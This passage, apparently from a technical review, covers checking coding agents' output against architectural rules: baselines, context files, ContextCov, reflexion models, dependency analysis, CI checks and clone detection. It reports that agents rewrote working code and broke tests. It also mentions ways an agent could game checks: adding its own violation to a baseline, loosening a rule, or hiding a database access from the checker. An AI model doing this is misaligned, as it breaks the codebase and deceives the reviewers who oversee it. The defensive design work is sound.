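The agent's cache would fail the first assertion because its import is not on the list. The second assertion makes developers delete an entry once they have fixed the violation, so that the violation cannot return unnoticed.

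This baseline can miss new violations and flag old ones. `web/admin_search.ts` already has the forbidden import, so an agent could add ten more queries to that file without failing the check. Renaming the file would make an old violation look new. Ghimire and Damian handled moved code by ignoring a new forbidden import if the same commit removed it elsewhere. An agent could also make the check pass by adding its own violation to the baseline, so a person should approve any additions.

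A baseline entry also differs from an exemption. By exempting `migrations/`, the team accepts that those scripts will always use the database directly. The two files in the baseline still break the rule, and the team intends to fix them.

### Describing the present design or stating a target

The rule "Do not import Material UI" could mean that a project doesn't use this library of buttons and menus, or that it is trying to stop using it. In one project that Ghimire and Damian examined, the context file clarified the rule by adding "we are actively removing it". The project had 132 of these imports when developers wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study. Other files contained similar rules without a note that the code did not yet follow them. An agent that reads such a rule and then finds dozens of counterexamples has to guess whether to follow the rule or the existing code.

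In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when the context file is out of date and the code is right. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention, such as reporting messages with `print`, and the existing code used another, such as `logging`. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project.

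The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's own tests then failed. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' preference for the file to their receiving it as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to give less weight.

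Adding one sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation to the user's own instructions largely reversed the result. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and stopped rewriting it. But in the Material UI project, the same sentence could do harm by encouraging agents to keep using the library the team is removing. The experiment included only projects in which the file, rather than the code, was outdated.

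A team therefore has to mark which rules are targets. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the catalogue application, the entry might be:

```
Target:    Only data/ queries the database.
Today:     reports/monthly_sales.ts and web/admin_search.ts
           still query it directly.
New code:  Follow the target. Do not copy the two old files.
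Old code:  Leave it alone unless the task is to migrate it.
```

The last line is meant to prevent the kind of rewriting that Codex CLI did. How well agents would follow such a note is unknown. Ghimire and Damian propose experiments on what agents do when existing code breaks a rule.

### Generating checks from instruction files

Writing every check by hand takes time, so Sharma built ContextCov to generate them from the instruction files that many projects already have. It keeps track of the headings above each instruction, because "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites the instruction so that it makes sense alone and assigns it to one of four kinds:

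| What the rule concerns | Example | How ContextCov checks it | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never use `npm run compile` | Intercepts the command | Blocks the command |
| Code patterns | Prefer `async/await` to `then` calls | Searches the code's syntax | Returns an error for the agent to fix |
| Structure | Files in `workbench/` must be in one of four subfolders | Examines file paths and dependencies | Returns an error for the agent to fix |
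| Intent | Do not use another component's storage keys | Asks an LLM judge | Gives a warning |

For the first three kinds, a coding agent writes a short Python program, which developers can read and correct before using it. The fourth kind produces only a warning, because the judge may be wrong.

ContextCov interprets unclear instructions strictly. If told to "Use pnpm" (a package installer), it blocks three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that false alarms are better than missed violations because false alarms push developers to write more precise rules.

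To test ContextCov, Sharma had a language model write instruction files for 12 Python projects, based on their documentation and settings. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks, which reported 5,435 possible violations in the projects' code. People reviewed 384 of these reports and found 82.8% correct, which suggests that more than 900 of the total were false alarms. If a team copied all 5,435 reports into a baseline, it would be planning to fix a lot of code that breaks no rule.

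An agent running on GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks in three ways, each time with the instruction file in its context. Without feedback, 67.0% of its patches had no violations. When a second language model criticised the patches, the figure fell to 50.3%. With up to five rounds of feedback from ContextCov, 88.3% of patches had no violations. The agent also resolved slightly more tasks with ContextCov (57.3%) than without feedback (53.0%).

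The 88.3% calls for some caution because the same checks gave the agent feedback and measured the result. In the other two conditions, the agent never saw the checks' reports. The experiment shows that an agent can usually satisfy a check when it receives a precise error, but not that the final code respects what the developers meant. Sharma reports that every remaining violation concerned code patterns, so the agent had fixed all the structural violations the checks could find.

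### Whether telling the agent is enough

In the runs without feedback, a third of the patches failed at least one check even though the agent had the rules. Some of these failures were probably false alarms. The agents in SWE-Shield also kept violating constraints after receiving them.

Several studies have examined whether context files help agents, but most measure success by tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) compared four agents with and without context files. On 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects, files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files generated by language models lowered it slightly and raised costs by 20% to 23%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex.

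Despite these results, agents did respond to some of what the context files said. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But general overviews of the codebase did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Passing the tests has little to do with respecting the design, so a context file could improve the design without changing the pass rate.

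The wording of a rule may also matter. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with 18 rules, removing them one at a time. The three rules that clearly helped were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and the four that clearly hurt were all positive instructions, such as "follow code style". This is weak evidence in favour of dependency rules, which are usually prohibitions, because the test used only 35 tasks and the pattern disappears if only changes in pass rate of more than ten percentage points are counted.

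In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that files with random rules raised the pass rate as much as carefully chosen ones, from 50.0% to 63.8%. But when they repeated the condition without rules in a later experiment, the agent passed 60.3%, so much of the apparent gain may be chance. Architectural rules had the lowest pass rate of the five types they compared, although the differences were not statistically significant. The rules were also general advice, such as "use the repository pattern", rather than decisions the projects had made, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent receives a project's real layering rule.

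*Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026) reports three experiments based on one case study. Architecture documents substantially improved how well the generated code conformed to the intended architecture. Adding an explicit implementation plan also improved the code's correctness and its division into modules. One case study can't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere, but the results are more relevant to design than pass rates are, because the experiments measured the design itself.

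Any rule that matters still needs a check, because a check applies the same test to every change. Ghimire and Damian cite a study that found agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on.

Once a check enforces a rule, the team has to decide whether to keep the rule in the context file as well. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) counts rules that automatic tools already enforce as a fault, because they take up space and distract from more important instructions. The study found such rules in 62 of 100 popular projects, and overlong files in 42. Its list of faults comes mainly from practitioners' articles, and experiments give it little support so far. Zhang and colleagues found no drop in the pass rate with up to 50 rules, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length. Formatting rules can probably go, since a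 tool can fix formatting afterwards. A layering rule is worth keeping, because an agent that learns of it only from a failed check may already have built the feature in the wrong place.

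## Checking dependencies against the intended layers

The catalogue check in the previous section enforces one rule. A layered design has many, and someone judging an agent's work on an unfamiliar system may not know which ones the code currently follows. Conformance checking compares the whole intended design with the code's dependencies, so it can reveal a forbidden dependency that nobody thought to write a test for.

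### Reflexion models

*Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) introduced the classic method. A developer draws the design they expect, and a tool marks where the code agrees with the drawing and where it differs.

Take a simplified catalogue application with three modules: the controllers, the data-access layer and the module that connects to the database. The developer starts by drawing an arrow for each use that the design allows:

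```
Controllers  ->  DataAccess  ->  Database
```

Next, the developer maps the source files to these modules. One line can cover a whole folder, which keeps the map short:

```
web/*       ->  Controllers
data/*      ->  DataAccess
database/*  ->  Database
```

A tool then extracts the dependencies from the code. These can be imports, function calls or uses of shared data, as long as the arrows in the drawing stand for the same thing. Suppose they stand for calls, and the tool finds 181 calls between the folders:

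```
web/   to  data/        120 calls
data/  to  database/     60 calls
web/   to  database/      1 call
```

The single call from `web/` to `database/` is the query in the agent's cache.

Finally, the tool replaces each function with its module and compares the result with the drawing. A convergence is an arrow that matches a dependency in the code. A divergence is a dependency with no arrow, and an absence is an arrow with no dependency.

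To define these exactly, let H be the set of arrows in the drawing and S the set of dependencies extracted from the code. Let m(x) be the set of modules to which the map assigns a piece of code x. The dependencies between modules are then

M = { (p, q) : there is a pair (a, b) in S with p in m(a) and q in m(b) }

and the three results are

- convergences = H ∩ M (in both sets)
- divergences = M \ H (in the code but not in the drawing)
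- absences = H \ M (in the drawing but not in the code)

In the example, H contains (Controllers, DataAccess) and (DataAccess, Database). M contains both of these and (Controllers, Database), so there are two convergences, one divergence and no absences. This definition also counts calls inside a module as divergences unless the drawing has an arrow from the module to itself, so a layer check should ignore such calls.

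Murphy and colleagues treat an arrow as a developer's prediction about the code, so an absence shows that the prediction was wrong. But in a layering rule, an arrow only means that a dependency is allowed, so an absence may not matter.

Sometimes the design requires a dependency, such as every controller calling a permission check. A reflexion model is a poor way to enforce this. If 39 controllers call the permission check and a new one does not, the arrow still represents 39 calls and counts as a convergence. An absence would appear only if no controller called it. The team needs a separate check that examines each controller file.

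### Why a percentage hides the violation

In the example, 180 of the 181 calls (99.4%) follow the design, but only two of the three arrows (67%) do. Neither figure identifies the file that needs fixing.

The percentage can also improve while the design gets worse. Suppose an agent's next feature adds 199 allowed calls and another direct query to the database. Now 379 of 381 calls follow the design, so the percentage rises from 99.45% to 99.48% even though the number of violations has doubled. Agents can add allowed calls quickly, so this could happen often.

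The one direct call also matters more than the 120 calls to the data-access layer, because only the direct call bypasses the code that hides withdrawn products. A useful report therefore lists every divergence with the files and lines that cause it. Murphy and colleagues built this into their tool, which showed the calling and called functions when the user selected an arrow.

### Refining the model and the map

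A divergence can mean that the code is wrong, the drawing is out of date, or the map puts a file in the wrong module. The developer has to look at the calls to find out which, correct the error, and rerun the comparison.

A walkthrough that the University of British Columbia last updated in 2000 gives an example from gcc, a compiler with about 297,000 lines of code. An engineer wants to reuse its back end, which optimises programs and generates machine code. In the drawing, the back end looks easy to separate, but the reflexion model shows divergences from the optimisation module to the parsing module. One of the calls behind them is to `mode_for_size` in `stor-layout.c`. The file's name suggests storage layout rather than parsing, so it would be reasonable to check whether the map puts the file in the right module before concluding that the two modules are entangled.

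Murphy and colleagues describe a deliberate divergence. An expert on virtual memory in Unix used their tool to study NetBSD, a version of Unix that was new to him. He drew the structure he expected, mapped the relevant parts of about 1,900 files to it with seven lines, and went through several reflexion models in an hour. He found that the file system called the pager, which he had not expected. He concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager. Anyone changing either module would need to know about this dependency.

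In a layered program of about 47,000 lines, the divergences the method found included a few places where modules broke the layering. In another case, an industrial partner compared a 6,000-line subsystem with its design documents and found no divergences. These are the inventors' own case reports, and they do not measure how many violations the method missed.

The effort varies with the purpose. At Microsoft, an engineer preparing to extract components from Excel ran the comparison several times a day for four weeks, and the map grew to almost 1,000 entries. *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis* (Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues, 2016) reports a study that introduced three kinds of analysis, one based on reflexion models, to five small and medium-sized companies. The systems had about 100,000 to 560,000 lines of code, and setting up an analysis usually took less than one person-hour.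 But the researchers also discussed every architectural violation with the company, to remove those it was willing to tolerate and to correct the model.

Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later, and architects often changed the model instead of the code. Changing the model can be right if the intended design has changed, but it can also be an easy way to avoid fixing a violation, so a person should approve changes to the model.

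### Code that the map leaves out

Murphy and colleagues designed reflexion models to help engineers understand a system, and say the approach is not meant to enforce a structure. *Software reflexion models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 2001), a later version of the work, describes the approach as "exploiting, rather than removing" the drift between design and code. A team that uses the method to block bad changes has to be stricter about the map from code to design.

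A partial map helps an engineer who is trying to understand a system, because they can ignore everything irrelevant to the task. In the gcc example, the engineer extracted about 8,000 calls and the reflexion model summarised 3,704 of them. When the map is used to enforce a design, however, the check misses violations in unmapped code. Suppose an agent puts its cache in a new folder called `cache/`, which is not in the map. The cache can then query the database directly without producing a divergence, because m(x) is empty for everything in that folder. The check should therefore fail whenever a source file belongs to no module.

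Loose filename patterns cause a similar problem. The NetBSD map assigned every file with "pager" in its name to the pager module. If the catalogue's map assigned every file with "data" in its name to the data-access layer, the check might allow a controller called `web/data_export.ts` to query the database. Mapping by folder is safer, and the check should also report any file that matches more than one module.

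### Other ways to state the rules

*Static Architecture-Conformance Checking* (Passos, Terra and colleagues, 2010) compares reflexion models, dependency structure matrices and source-code query languages by applying them to a simple personal information manager. A small program can show how the techniques differ, but not which would find the most violations in a large system. Teams can also use constraint languages, architecture tests and import linters.

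#### Dependency structure matrices

A dependency structure matrix lists the modules along both sides of a table. Sangal and colleagues proposed using such matrices to manage software architecture in 2005. In the matrix below, each number is how often the module in the column calls the module in the row:

```
                  1      2      3
1  Controllers    -
2  DataAccess   120      -
3  Database       1     60      -
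```

When the highest layer is listed first, calls to lower layers appear below the diagonal. If the data-access layer called a controller, a number would appear above the diagonal, in row 1 and column 2. This makes upward calls and cycles easy to spot. The matrix works better than a diagram when there are too many modules to draw, since a diagram of 50 modules could have 2,450 arrows. It also helps when nobody is sure what the layers are, because a tool can try different orders to find one with few numbers above the diagonal.

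The agent's direct query is less obvious. It goes down the layers but skips one, so it appears below the diagonal, like the allowed calls. To catch it, the team still has to specify that this cell should be zero.

#### Source-code query languages

A query language lets a developer search code in much the same way as a database. Gleirscher and colleagues name Semmle's .QL as an example. For the catalogue, a query in ordinary words might be:

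```
find every call
  made from a file outside data/
  where an argument is a piece of text that starts with "SELECT"
```

This would catch a controller that sends its own database query through a general-purpose function in `data/`, which the import check in the previous section misses. A reflexion model would not flag it either, because the arrow from the controllers to the data-access layer is allowed. Query languages are better for rules like this, which depend on how the code uses a dependency. But each query is a small program that someone has to write and test. The one above, for example, would miss a database query that starts with "UPDATE".

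Gleirscher and colleagues repeat a criticism that matrices and query languages rely too heavily on the existing code to describe an architecture independently of it. This matters when the design includes modules that nobody has built yet. A developer can draw such modules in a reflexion model from the start. The criticism matters less for stopping an agent from adding a forbidden dependency to existing code.

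#### Constraint languages

Dependency constraint languages are narrower and easier to read. Terra and Valente, in *Verificação Estática de Arquiteturas de Software utilizando Restrições de Dependência*, describe a system in which architects declare the acceptable and unacceptable dependencies and a tool checks them automatically. Greifenberg, Müller and Rumpe (2015), in *Architectural Consistency Checking in Plugin-Based Software Systems*, developed a language called DepCoL with an industrial partner whose applications comprised about 800 plugins. In a similar style, the catalogue's rules might look like this:

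```
group web {
    [critical] forbid dependency to group database;
    tolerate dependency to group legacy_reports;
}
```

DepCoL allows every dependency by default. Architects can forbid a dependency and assign a severity, or they can tolerate one that they may forbid later or are still unsure about, which produces a warning. They can also write a rule for a large group and then refine it for particular members. This suits an organisation with many modules and justified exceptions, but a small team may not want to maintain another language for a few rules.

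When agents create new modules, it matters whether dependencies are allowed or forbidden by default. A new module starts with no restrictions if they are allowed. Forbidding them by default, as in a reflexion model, means someone has to approve each new kind of dependency, which takes more work but is safer for a system that changes quickly.

Rules can also restrict which parts of a module other modules may use. For example, the controllers might be allowed to depend on `data/products.ts` but not on the files in `data/internal/`. A check that compares whole modules would accept both dependencies. An agent searching for a useful function could easily find an internal one, so this kind of rule is worth adding for modules with a small public interface.

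#### Tests and import linters

Teams that already know their rules can write them as tests. ArchUnit, a free library for Java, checks dependencies between packages, classes and layers, and also finds cycles. It works with any ordinary Java unit-testing framework. A Java version of the catalogue rule would be:

```
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..web..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat()
    .resideInAPackage("..database..")
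```

An import linter does a similar job by comparing import lines with a list of forbidden imports. Some projects in Ghimire and Damian's study enforce their rules with `no-restricted-imports`, a rule in the JavaScript linter ESLint.

A test or linter is the sensible place to start for most teams working with coding agents. The agent probably runs both anyway, so it gets the error while it can still change its approach. But these checks only cover rules that someone has written. A reflexion model is more useful for a reviewer who has inherited a system and wants to know where it departs from the design.

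### How many dependencies the tools find

All these techniques rely on a program that extracts dependencies from the code, so they can't report a violation if the program misses the dependency that causes it.

*The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues, 2017) tested ten tools on Java code written for the purpose. The code contained 34 types of dependency, such as calling a method, reading a variable, extending a class and using an annotation. On average, the tools reported 77% of the dependencies in this code and 72% of those in one module of FreeMind, an open-source mind-mapping program. The tools differed widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

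The tools probably miss fewer than 23% of layering violations. A controller that uses the database connection will often import it, declare a variable for it and call one of its methods, and a tool needs to find only one of these dependencies to report the forbidden link. The researchers deliberately separated them in the benchmark. According to their test manual, *Accuracy Test of Software Architecture Compliance Checking Tools* (2015), many test classes inherit their variables from a shared base class, so that each contains little besides the type of dependency under test.

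Agents can nevertheless write code in which the obvious signs are missing:

```
import { products } from "../data/products";

const db = products.getConnection();
db.query("SELECT * FROM products");
```

This controller imports only from the data-access layer. A check that reads import lines would accept it, while a tool that works out the type of `db` could report the call. Checkers that read compiled code, such as ArchUnit, have an advantage here because Java's compiled form records which class each method call refers to. But they can miss dependencies on simple constants, because the Java compiler copies a constant's value into the code that uses it, which removes the dependency from the compiled version.

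Import checkers also have to work out which file each import refers to. Ghimire and Damian's checker, described in the previous section, missed violations of five of the 40 rules sampled from the 129 that seemed to hold. That count excludes dependencies in build files and code loaded at runtime, so the missed violations were all ordinary imports that the checker should have found. At that rate, about 16 of the 129 rules would have hidden violations, although a sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate. They attribute missed imports partly to Java and C# packages that do not match folders, and to custom settings in bundlers, the tools that combine a web application's files.

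A checker that cannot resolve any imports reports no violations, just as it would for code that follows every rule. Printing the number of dependencies found and investigating any sudden fall can help catch this failure. Teams can also use the design of the benchmark by Pruijt and colleagues, who wrote 64 cases that break a rule and copied the same code into packages where no rule applies. Any violation a tool reports in the copies is a false alarm. For the catalogue, a team could write one small file for each way of reaching the database, put a copy in a test version of `web/` and another in a test version of `data/`, and confirm that the check rejects only the first.

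### Dependencies that leave no trace in the imports

Some dependencies do not appear as an ordinary reference from one piece of code to another. The direct dependencies in the Pruijt benchmark are all ordinary references, so the 23% does not include the problems described below.

| How the dependency arises | Example in the catalogue | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection: the program finds code by name while running | A controller builds the name "database/connection" from two pieces of text and loads it | Calls that load code by name, which the team can forbid in `web/` |
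| Dependency injection: a framework supplies an object that the code needs | The framework gives a controller a database connection at startup | The framework's configuration |
| Build files: a module declares a dependency outside its source code | The build file for `web/` lists the PostgreSQL library | Build and manifest files |
| Runtime loading: the program picks up extra components when it starts | A plugin in a separate folder queries the database | The components loaded in the running program |
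| Shared database tables | A reporting program writes to a table that belongs to the catalogue | Database permissions and query logs |
| Calls over a network | A controller calls the private address of the stock service | Network rules and records of requests |

Dependency injection is the hardest to judge because designers often use it to keep layers apart. Suppose the business layer defines an interface, `ProductStore`, that lists the operations any product store must offer. The data-access layer implements it using PostgreSQL, and the framework connects the two at startup. The business code never mentions PostgreSQL, as the designers intended.

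A tool can try to include such connections. FernUniversität in Hagen's *Indirect Dependencies* describes a class C that calls a method on an object of type A. If B is a subtype of A with its own version of the method, the call may run B's code, so the analysis adds an indirect dependency from C to B. In the catalogue, this analysis would add a dependency from the business layer to the PostgreSQL code, and the tool might report the intended design as a violation. A layer check should therefore normally use the declared types, and the team can check separately which objects the framework is allowed to give to controllers.

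Build files are easier to check, since a program can read them too. Greifenberg and colleagues' checker reads only these files, and it counts one plugin as depending on another if the first plugin's manifest file lists the second as required. This works well for rules about whole plugins but doesn't show which classes use each other. A team can run both kinds of check and compare the results. For example, if the build file for `web/` lists a database library that no file in `web/` imports, either the entry is left over or some code loads the library in a way the import checker can't detect.

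For shared tables and network calls, the forbidden connection is in text, such as a table name or an address, like the storage keys in the Visual Studio Code example. Searching for known names will find some of these connections. If the two parts run as separate programs, the team can also give each its own database account and block access to tables it does not own. Separate accounts would not stop the catalogue cache, because the controllers and the data-access layer run in the same program and probably share an account.

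Another approach is to observe the system while it runs. Nicolaescu (2018) argues that static checks have important limits for modern systems and presents ARAMIS, a method and tool for checking architecture conformance from behaviour. Observation can reveal which object a framework supplied and which service received a request, but it only covers code that runs during that time. If a cache queries the database directly, but only after a rare failure, the violation could go unnoticed for months, whereas a static check would find the import immediately.

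### Mining likely violations from version history

If nobody has written the rules down, the project's history may still help find violations. *Mining architectural violations from version history* (Maffort, Valente and colleagues, 2015) combines four heuristics that look for suspicious dependencies in the current code and in past versions. The approach needs a rough map of the system's components but no list of allowed dependencies.

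A dependency is suspicious if it is rare among similar files, and more suspicious if developers have removed others like it. Suppose 39 of the catalogue's 40 controllers get their data from `data/`, one imports the database connection, and developers have deleted that import from other controllers three times. Even without a written rule, this is good evidence that the team does not want controllers to use the connection. The same approach can find a missing dependency that a reflexion model would overlook, such as when one controller out of 40 does not call the permission check.

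Ghimire and Damian found that about 54% to 63% of the reported violations on three systems were real, so a reviewer should expect about 37 to 46 false alarms in every 100 reports. That is too many for a check that blocks changes but acceptable for a list of questions to ask the team. When a developer confirms a report, the team can write the rule down and enforce it with an ordinary test. The precision figures do not measure how many violations the heuristics missed.

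Coding agents could make this method less reliable because it assumes that most code follows the design and violations are rare. If agents copy the direct query into 15 of the 40 controllers before anyone notices, it will no longer look unusual. A project that agents built in a few weeks may also have no history of developers removing bad dependencies. Mining is therefore likely to work best on an older project, using the history from before agents began making most of the changes.

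### Where to run the check

An early check gives the agent a chance to correct its approach, but only a check that can block the change is sure to have an effect. Greifenberg and colleagues built their check into the developers' editor, where it rechecks a plugin as soon as its dependencies change. A coding agent can get the same early feedback by running the check as a command after each edit.

The check should also run in continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each proposed change on a server, because an agent might forget or skip a check it has to run itself. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which developers fixed violations before each release once a conformance check ran in continuous integration. They also found that, in general, teams rarely fix what conformance tools report. The contrast suggests that the timing of the report matters.

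The check should examine the whole project as it would look after the merge, not just the files that a change edits. If an agent moves a file from `data/` to `web/`, the file's existing database import becomes a violation even though no line in the file has changed. Two pull requests can also break a rule together when neither does so alone, for example if one moves a file to `web/` and the other adds a database import to it.

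To avoid failing on old code, a team can keep a baseline, as described in the previous section, or compare the two versions directly:

```
RULES  = load_rules(main_branch)
before = count_violations(main_branch, RULES)
after  = count_violations(merged_result, RULES)

for link in after:
    assert after[link] <= before.get(link, 0)
```

Each link pairs a source file with a forbidden module it uses, and the link's count is the number of calls the file makes to that module. Counting calls detects additions that the earlier baseline missed, such as ten new queries in `web/admin_search.ts`, which would now raise the count and fail the check.

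Both runs use the rules and the map from the main branch, so an agent can't pass by loosening a rule in the same change. If a feature needs a new module or exception, someone can approve it first. The agent also has no list of old violations to edit. But the comparison accepts any violation already in the main branch. If someone merges one in an emergency, the next run will treat it as old, whereas a check against a baseline would keep failing until the team added the violation to the baseline.

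This check also has to account for renamed files. Ghimire and Damian followed renames in the version history when they looked for newly added violations. Their program examined 7,480 commits that touched code covered by a rule and flagged 30, or about one in 250. Human reviewers confirmed 14 of the 30. A similar check would rarely interrupt developers, but about half of its alarms might be false, so someone should review the rule before requiring the agent to change the code.

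The researchers also read 100 of the commits that the program had not flagged and found no missed violations. This is limited evidence, because real violations are so rare that a random sample of 100 would probably contain none even if the program had missed several. Finding none in 100 is compatible with violations in up to about 3% of the unflagged commits, which would be more than 200 commits.

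The wording of the failure message affects what the agent does next. A message that names the forbidden import, gives the reason for the rule and points to the correct route leaves less room for guessing:

```
web/catalogue_controller.ts, line 2, imports database/connection.
Only data/ may query the database, because it hides products
withdrawn from sale. Use listProducts() from data/products.ts.
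```

In the ContextCov experiment, agents that received precise errors usually satisfied the check. But an agent could remove this error by fetching the connection through `products.getConnection()` or by loading the module by name at runtime. When a change clears a dependency violation, the reviewer should confirm that the code now uses `listProducts()` and doesn't still access the database in a way the checker can't detect.

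## Finding code that was rebuilt instead of reused

An agent can follow every layering rule and still write a function that the project already has. Dependency checks don't catch this because they look for forbidden imports, and the problem here is that the agent didn't import the existing function.

### The four types of clone

Researchers usually sort code clones into four types, according to how much the copies differ. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul give the common definitions. Applied to the catalogue's price formatter, which turns 1999 cents into "$19.99", they look like this:

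```
// The existing function, in billing/money.ts
function toCurrency(amount) {
    const dollars = amount / 100;
    return "$" + dollars.toFixed(2);
}

// Type 1: only spacing and comments differ
function toCurrency(amount) {
    const dollars = amount / 100;    // convert from cents

    return "$" + dollars.toFixed(2);
}

// Type 2: names or fixed values differ too
function formatPrice(cents) {
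    const value = cents / 100;
    return "$" + value.toFixed(2);
}

// Type 3: some statements differ as well
function formatPrice(cents) {
    if (cents === 0) return "Free";
    const value = cents / 100;
    return "$" + value.toFixed(2);
}

// Type 4: different code that does the same job
function formatPrice(cents) {
    const digits = String(cents).padStart(3, "0");
    return "$" + digits.slice(0, -2) + "." + digits.slice(-2);
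}
```

The type 4 version treats the price as text and puts a decimal point before the last two digits. It agrees with the original for ordinary prices but turns a refund of 50 cents into "$-.50" instead of "$-0.50". Whether the two functions do the same job depends on whether the shop ever formats refunds.

The definition of type 3 sets no limit on how many statements may differ, so researchers disagree about where type 4 begins. An early definition of type 4, which Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul quote from a 1993 paper, covers functionally identical code whose author may not have known that a function for the job already existed. This fairly describes what agents do. No program can decide for every pair of functions whether they always behave alike, so type 4 detectors can only approximate.

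### How detectors compare code

| Method | What it compares | Types it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Lines, ignoring spacing and comments | 1 |
| Token matching | Sequences of symbols, ignoring names | 1, 2 and, with some tolerance, 3 |
| Syntax trees | The grammatical structure of the code | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Program dependence graphs | Which statements affect which others | 1, 2, 3 and a few of type 4 |
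| Learned embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent what code is about | All four, with many errors |
| Execution | Outputs for the same inputs | All four, if the functions can run on their own |

Token matching is the main method for finding duplicated code. *“Cloning considered harmful” considered harmful* (Kapser and Godfrey, 2008) describes a typical tool. It splits the code into tokens, such as names, operators and keywords, and replaces every name inside a function with the same placeholder, so `dollars = amount / 100` and `value = cents / 100` become identical. The tool stores the resulting sequence in a suffix tree, an index that makes repeated stretches quick to find. Finally, it checks that the names correspond one to one, so `x = 1; f(x, y)` matches `a = 1; g(a, b)` but not `b = 1; g(a, b)`.

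To find type 3 clones, a detector has to tolerate some differences. The detector that Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues built for *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2009) allowed up to five changed, added or missing statements, as long as they made up no more than a fifth of the clone. For Java and C#, they set it to ignore clones shorter than ten statements. With those settings, it would miss even an exact copy of the price formatter, which has two statements. Finding rebuilt helper functions this short requires a lower minimum length, which is likely to produce more false matches.

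A syntax tree represents how the parts of a program nest. For example, a `return` statement may contain an addition, which contains a function call. Detectors group subtrees of similar shape and compare only those within a group. Building the tree requires a grammar for the language, which can be hard to obtain for an old language such as Cobol.

In a program dependence graph, each statement is a node, and an arrow connects one statement to another if the second uses the first's result or if the first determines whether the second runs. Swapping two unrelated statements leaves the graph unchanged, so comparing graphs finds reordered copies that token matching misses. It would still miss the type 4 price formatter, whose steps are different. Searching for matching pieces of large graphs is also slow, and Juergens and colleagues considered two tools that use this method unusable on industrial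 systems.

An embedding model converts each function into a vector, a list of numbers, and its training pushes functions with similar purposes towards similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two code embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Because embeddings also reflect vocabulary, a function that formats prices may score as very similar to one that reads them.

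Running two functions and comparing their outputs can reveal that they do the same thing even when their code looks different. In *HyClone* (2025), Liang, Ying and colleagues first ask a language model whether two Python functions are clones. If the model answers no, the model writes test inputs for each function, and the tool discards any that cause an error. The tool then runs both functions on both sets of inputs and counts them as clones if at least 80% of the outputs match on each set.

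### How accurate they are

Precision is the share of reported clones that are real, and recall is the share of real clones that the detector reports. Precision is good for copied text. Juergens and colleagues checked their detector's reports by hand on five systems and found that, on average, 96% of the exact clone groups and 83% of the type 3 groups were real.

Results for type 4 are much worse. Liang and colleagues compared three language models with and without execution on 751 pairs:

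| Model | Precision, model alone | Recall, model alone | Precision, with execution | Recall, with execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 6% | 51% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 58% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53% | 68% | 49% | 85% |

Running the code found most of the clones that the models had missed, but about half of the reported matches were still wrong. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate. Scale is the larger problem. With execution, the tool wrongly matched 17% to 20% of the pairs that were not clones, so at that rate, comparing one new function with 2,000 existing ones would produce more than 300 false matches. Most unrelated functions are probably easier to rule out than the pairs in this dataset, but it still makes sense to shortlist candidates by other means and run only those.

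Embeddings can produce that list, but the score that should count as a match varies widely. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) had ChatGPT-4o summarise functions written for blockchains, compared the summaries with three embedding models, and counted any pair with a similarity above 0.8 as a clone. One model found 31% of the real clones and rejected 84% of the other pairs. Another found 93% of the clones but rejected none of the other pairs, so it could not tell the two apart. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that the best cut-off for a single model ranged from 0.26 on one dataset to at least 0.53 on another. A reviewer will do better reading the ten most similar functions than relying on a fixed cut-off.

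Language models that judge pairs of code snippets directly tend to miss the clones that look least alike. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025), recall fell as textual similarity fell, while precision stayed fairly high. None of the models did equally well on datasets from different collections of code.

### Why published scores can mislead

Many papers report far better results for type 4, often with F1 scores above 0.9. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Many of these scores come from BigCloneBench, a collection of more than eight million pairs of Java methods.

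Its creators asked people whether individual methods performed one of 43 common functions, such as copying a file. A program then recorded every pair of methods with the same label as clones. But a method could receive a label for a minor step. For example, a method that uploads a file to a server counts as "Copy File", so it is recorded as a clone of every other method that copies a file for any reason.

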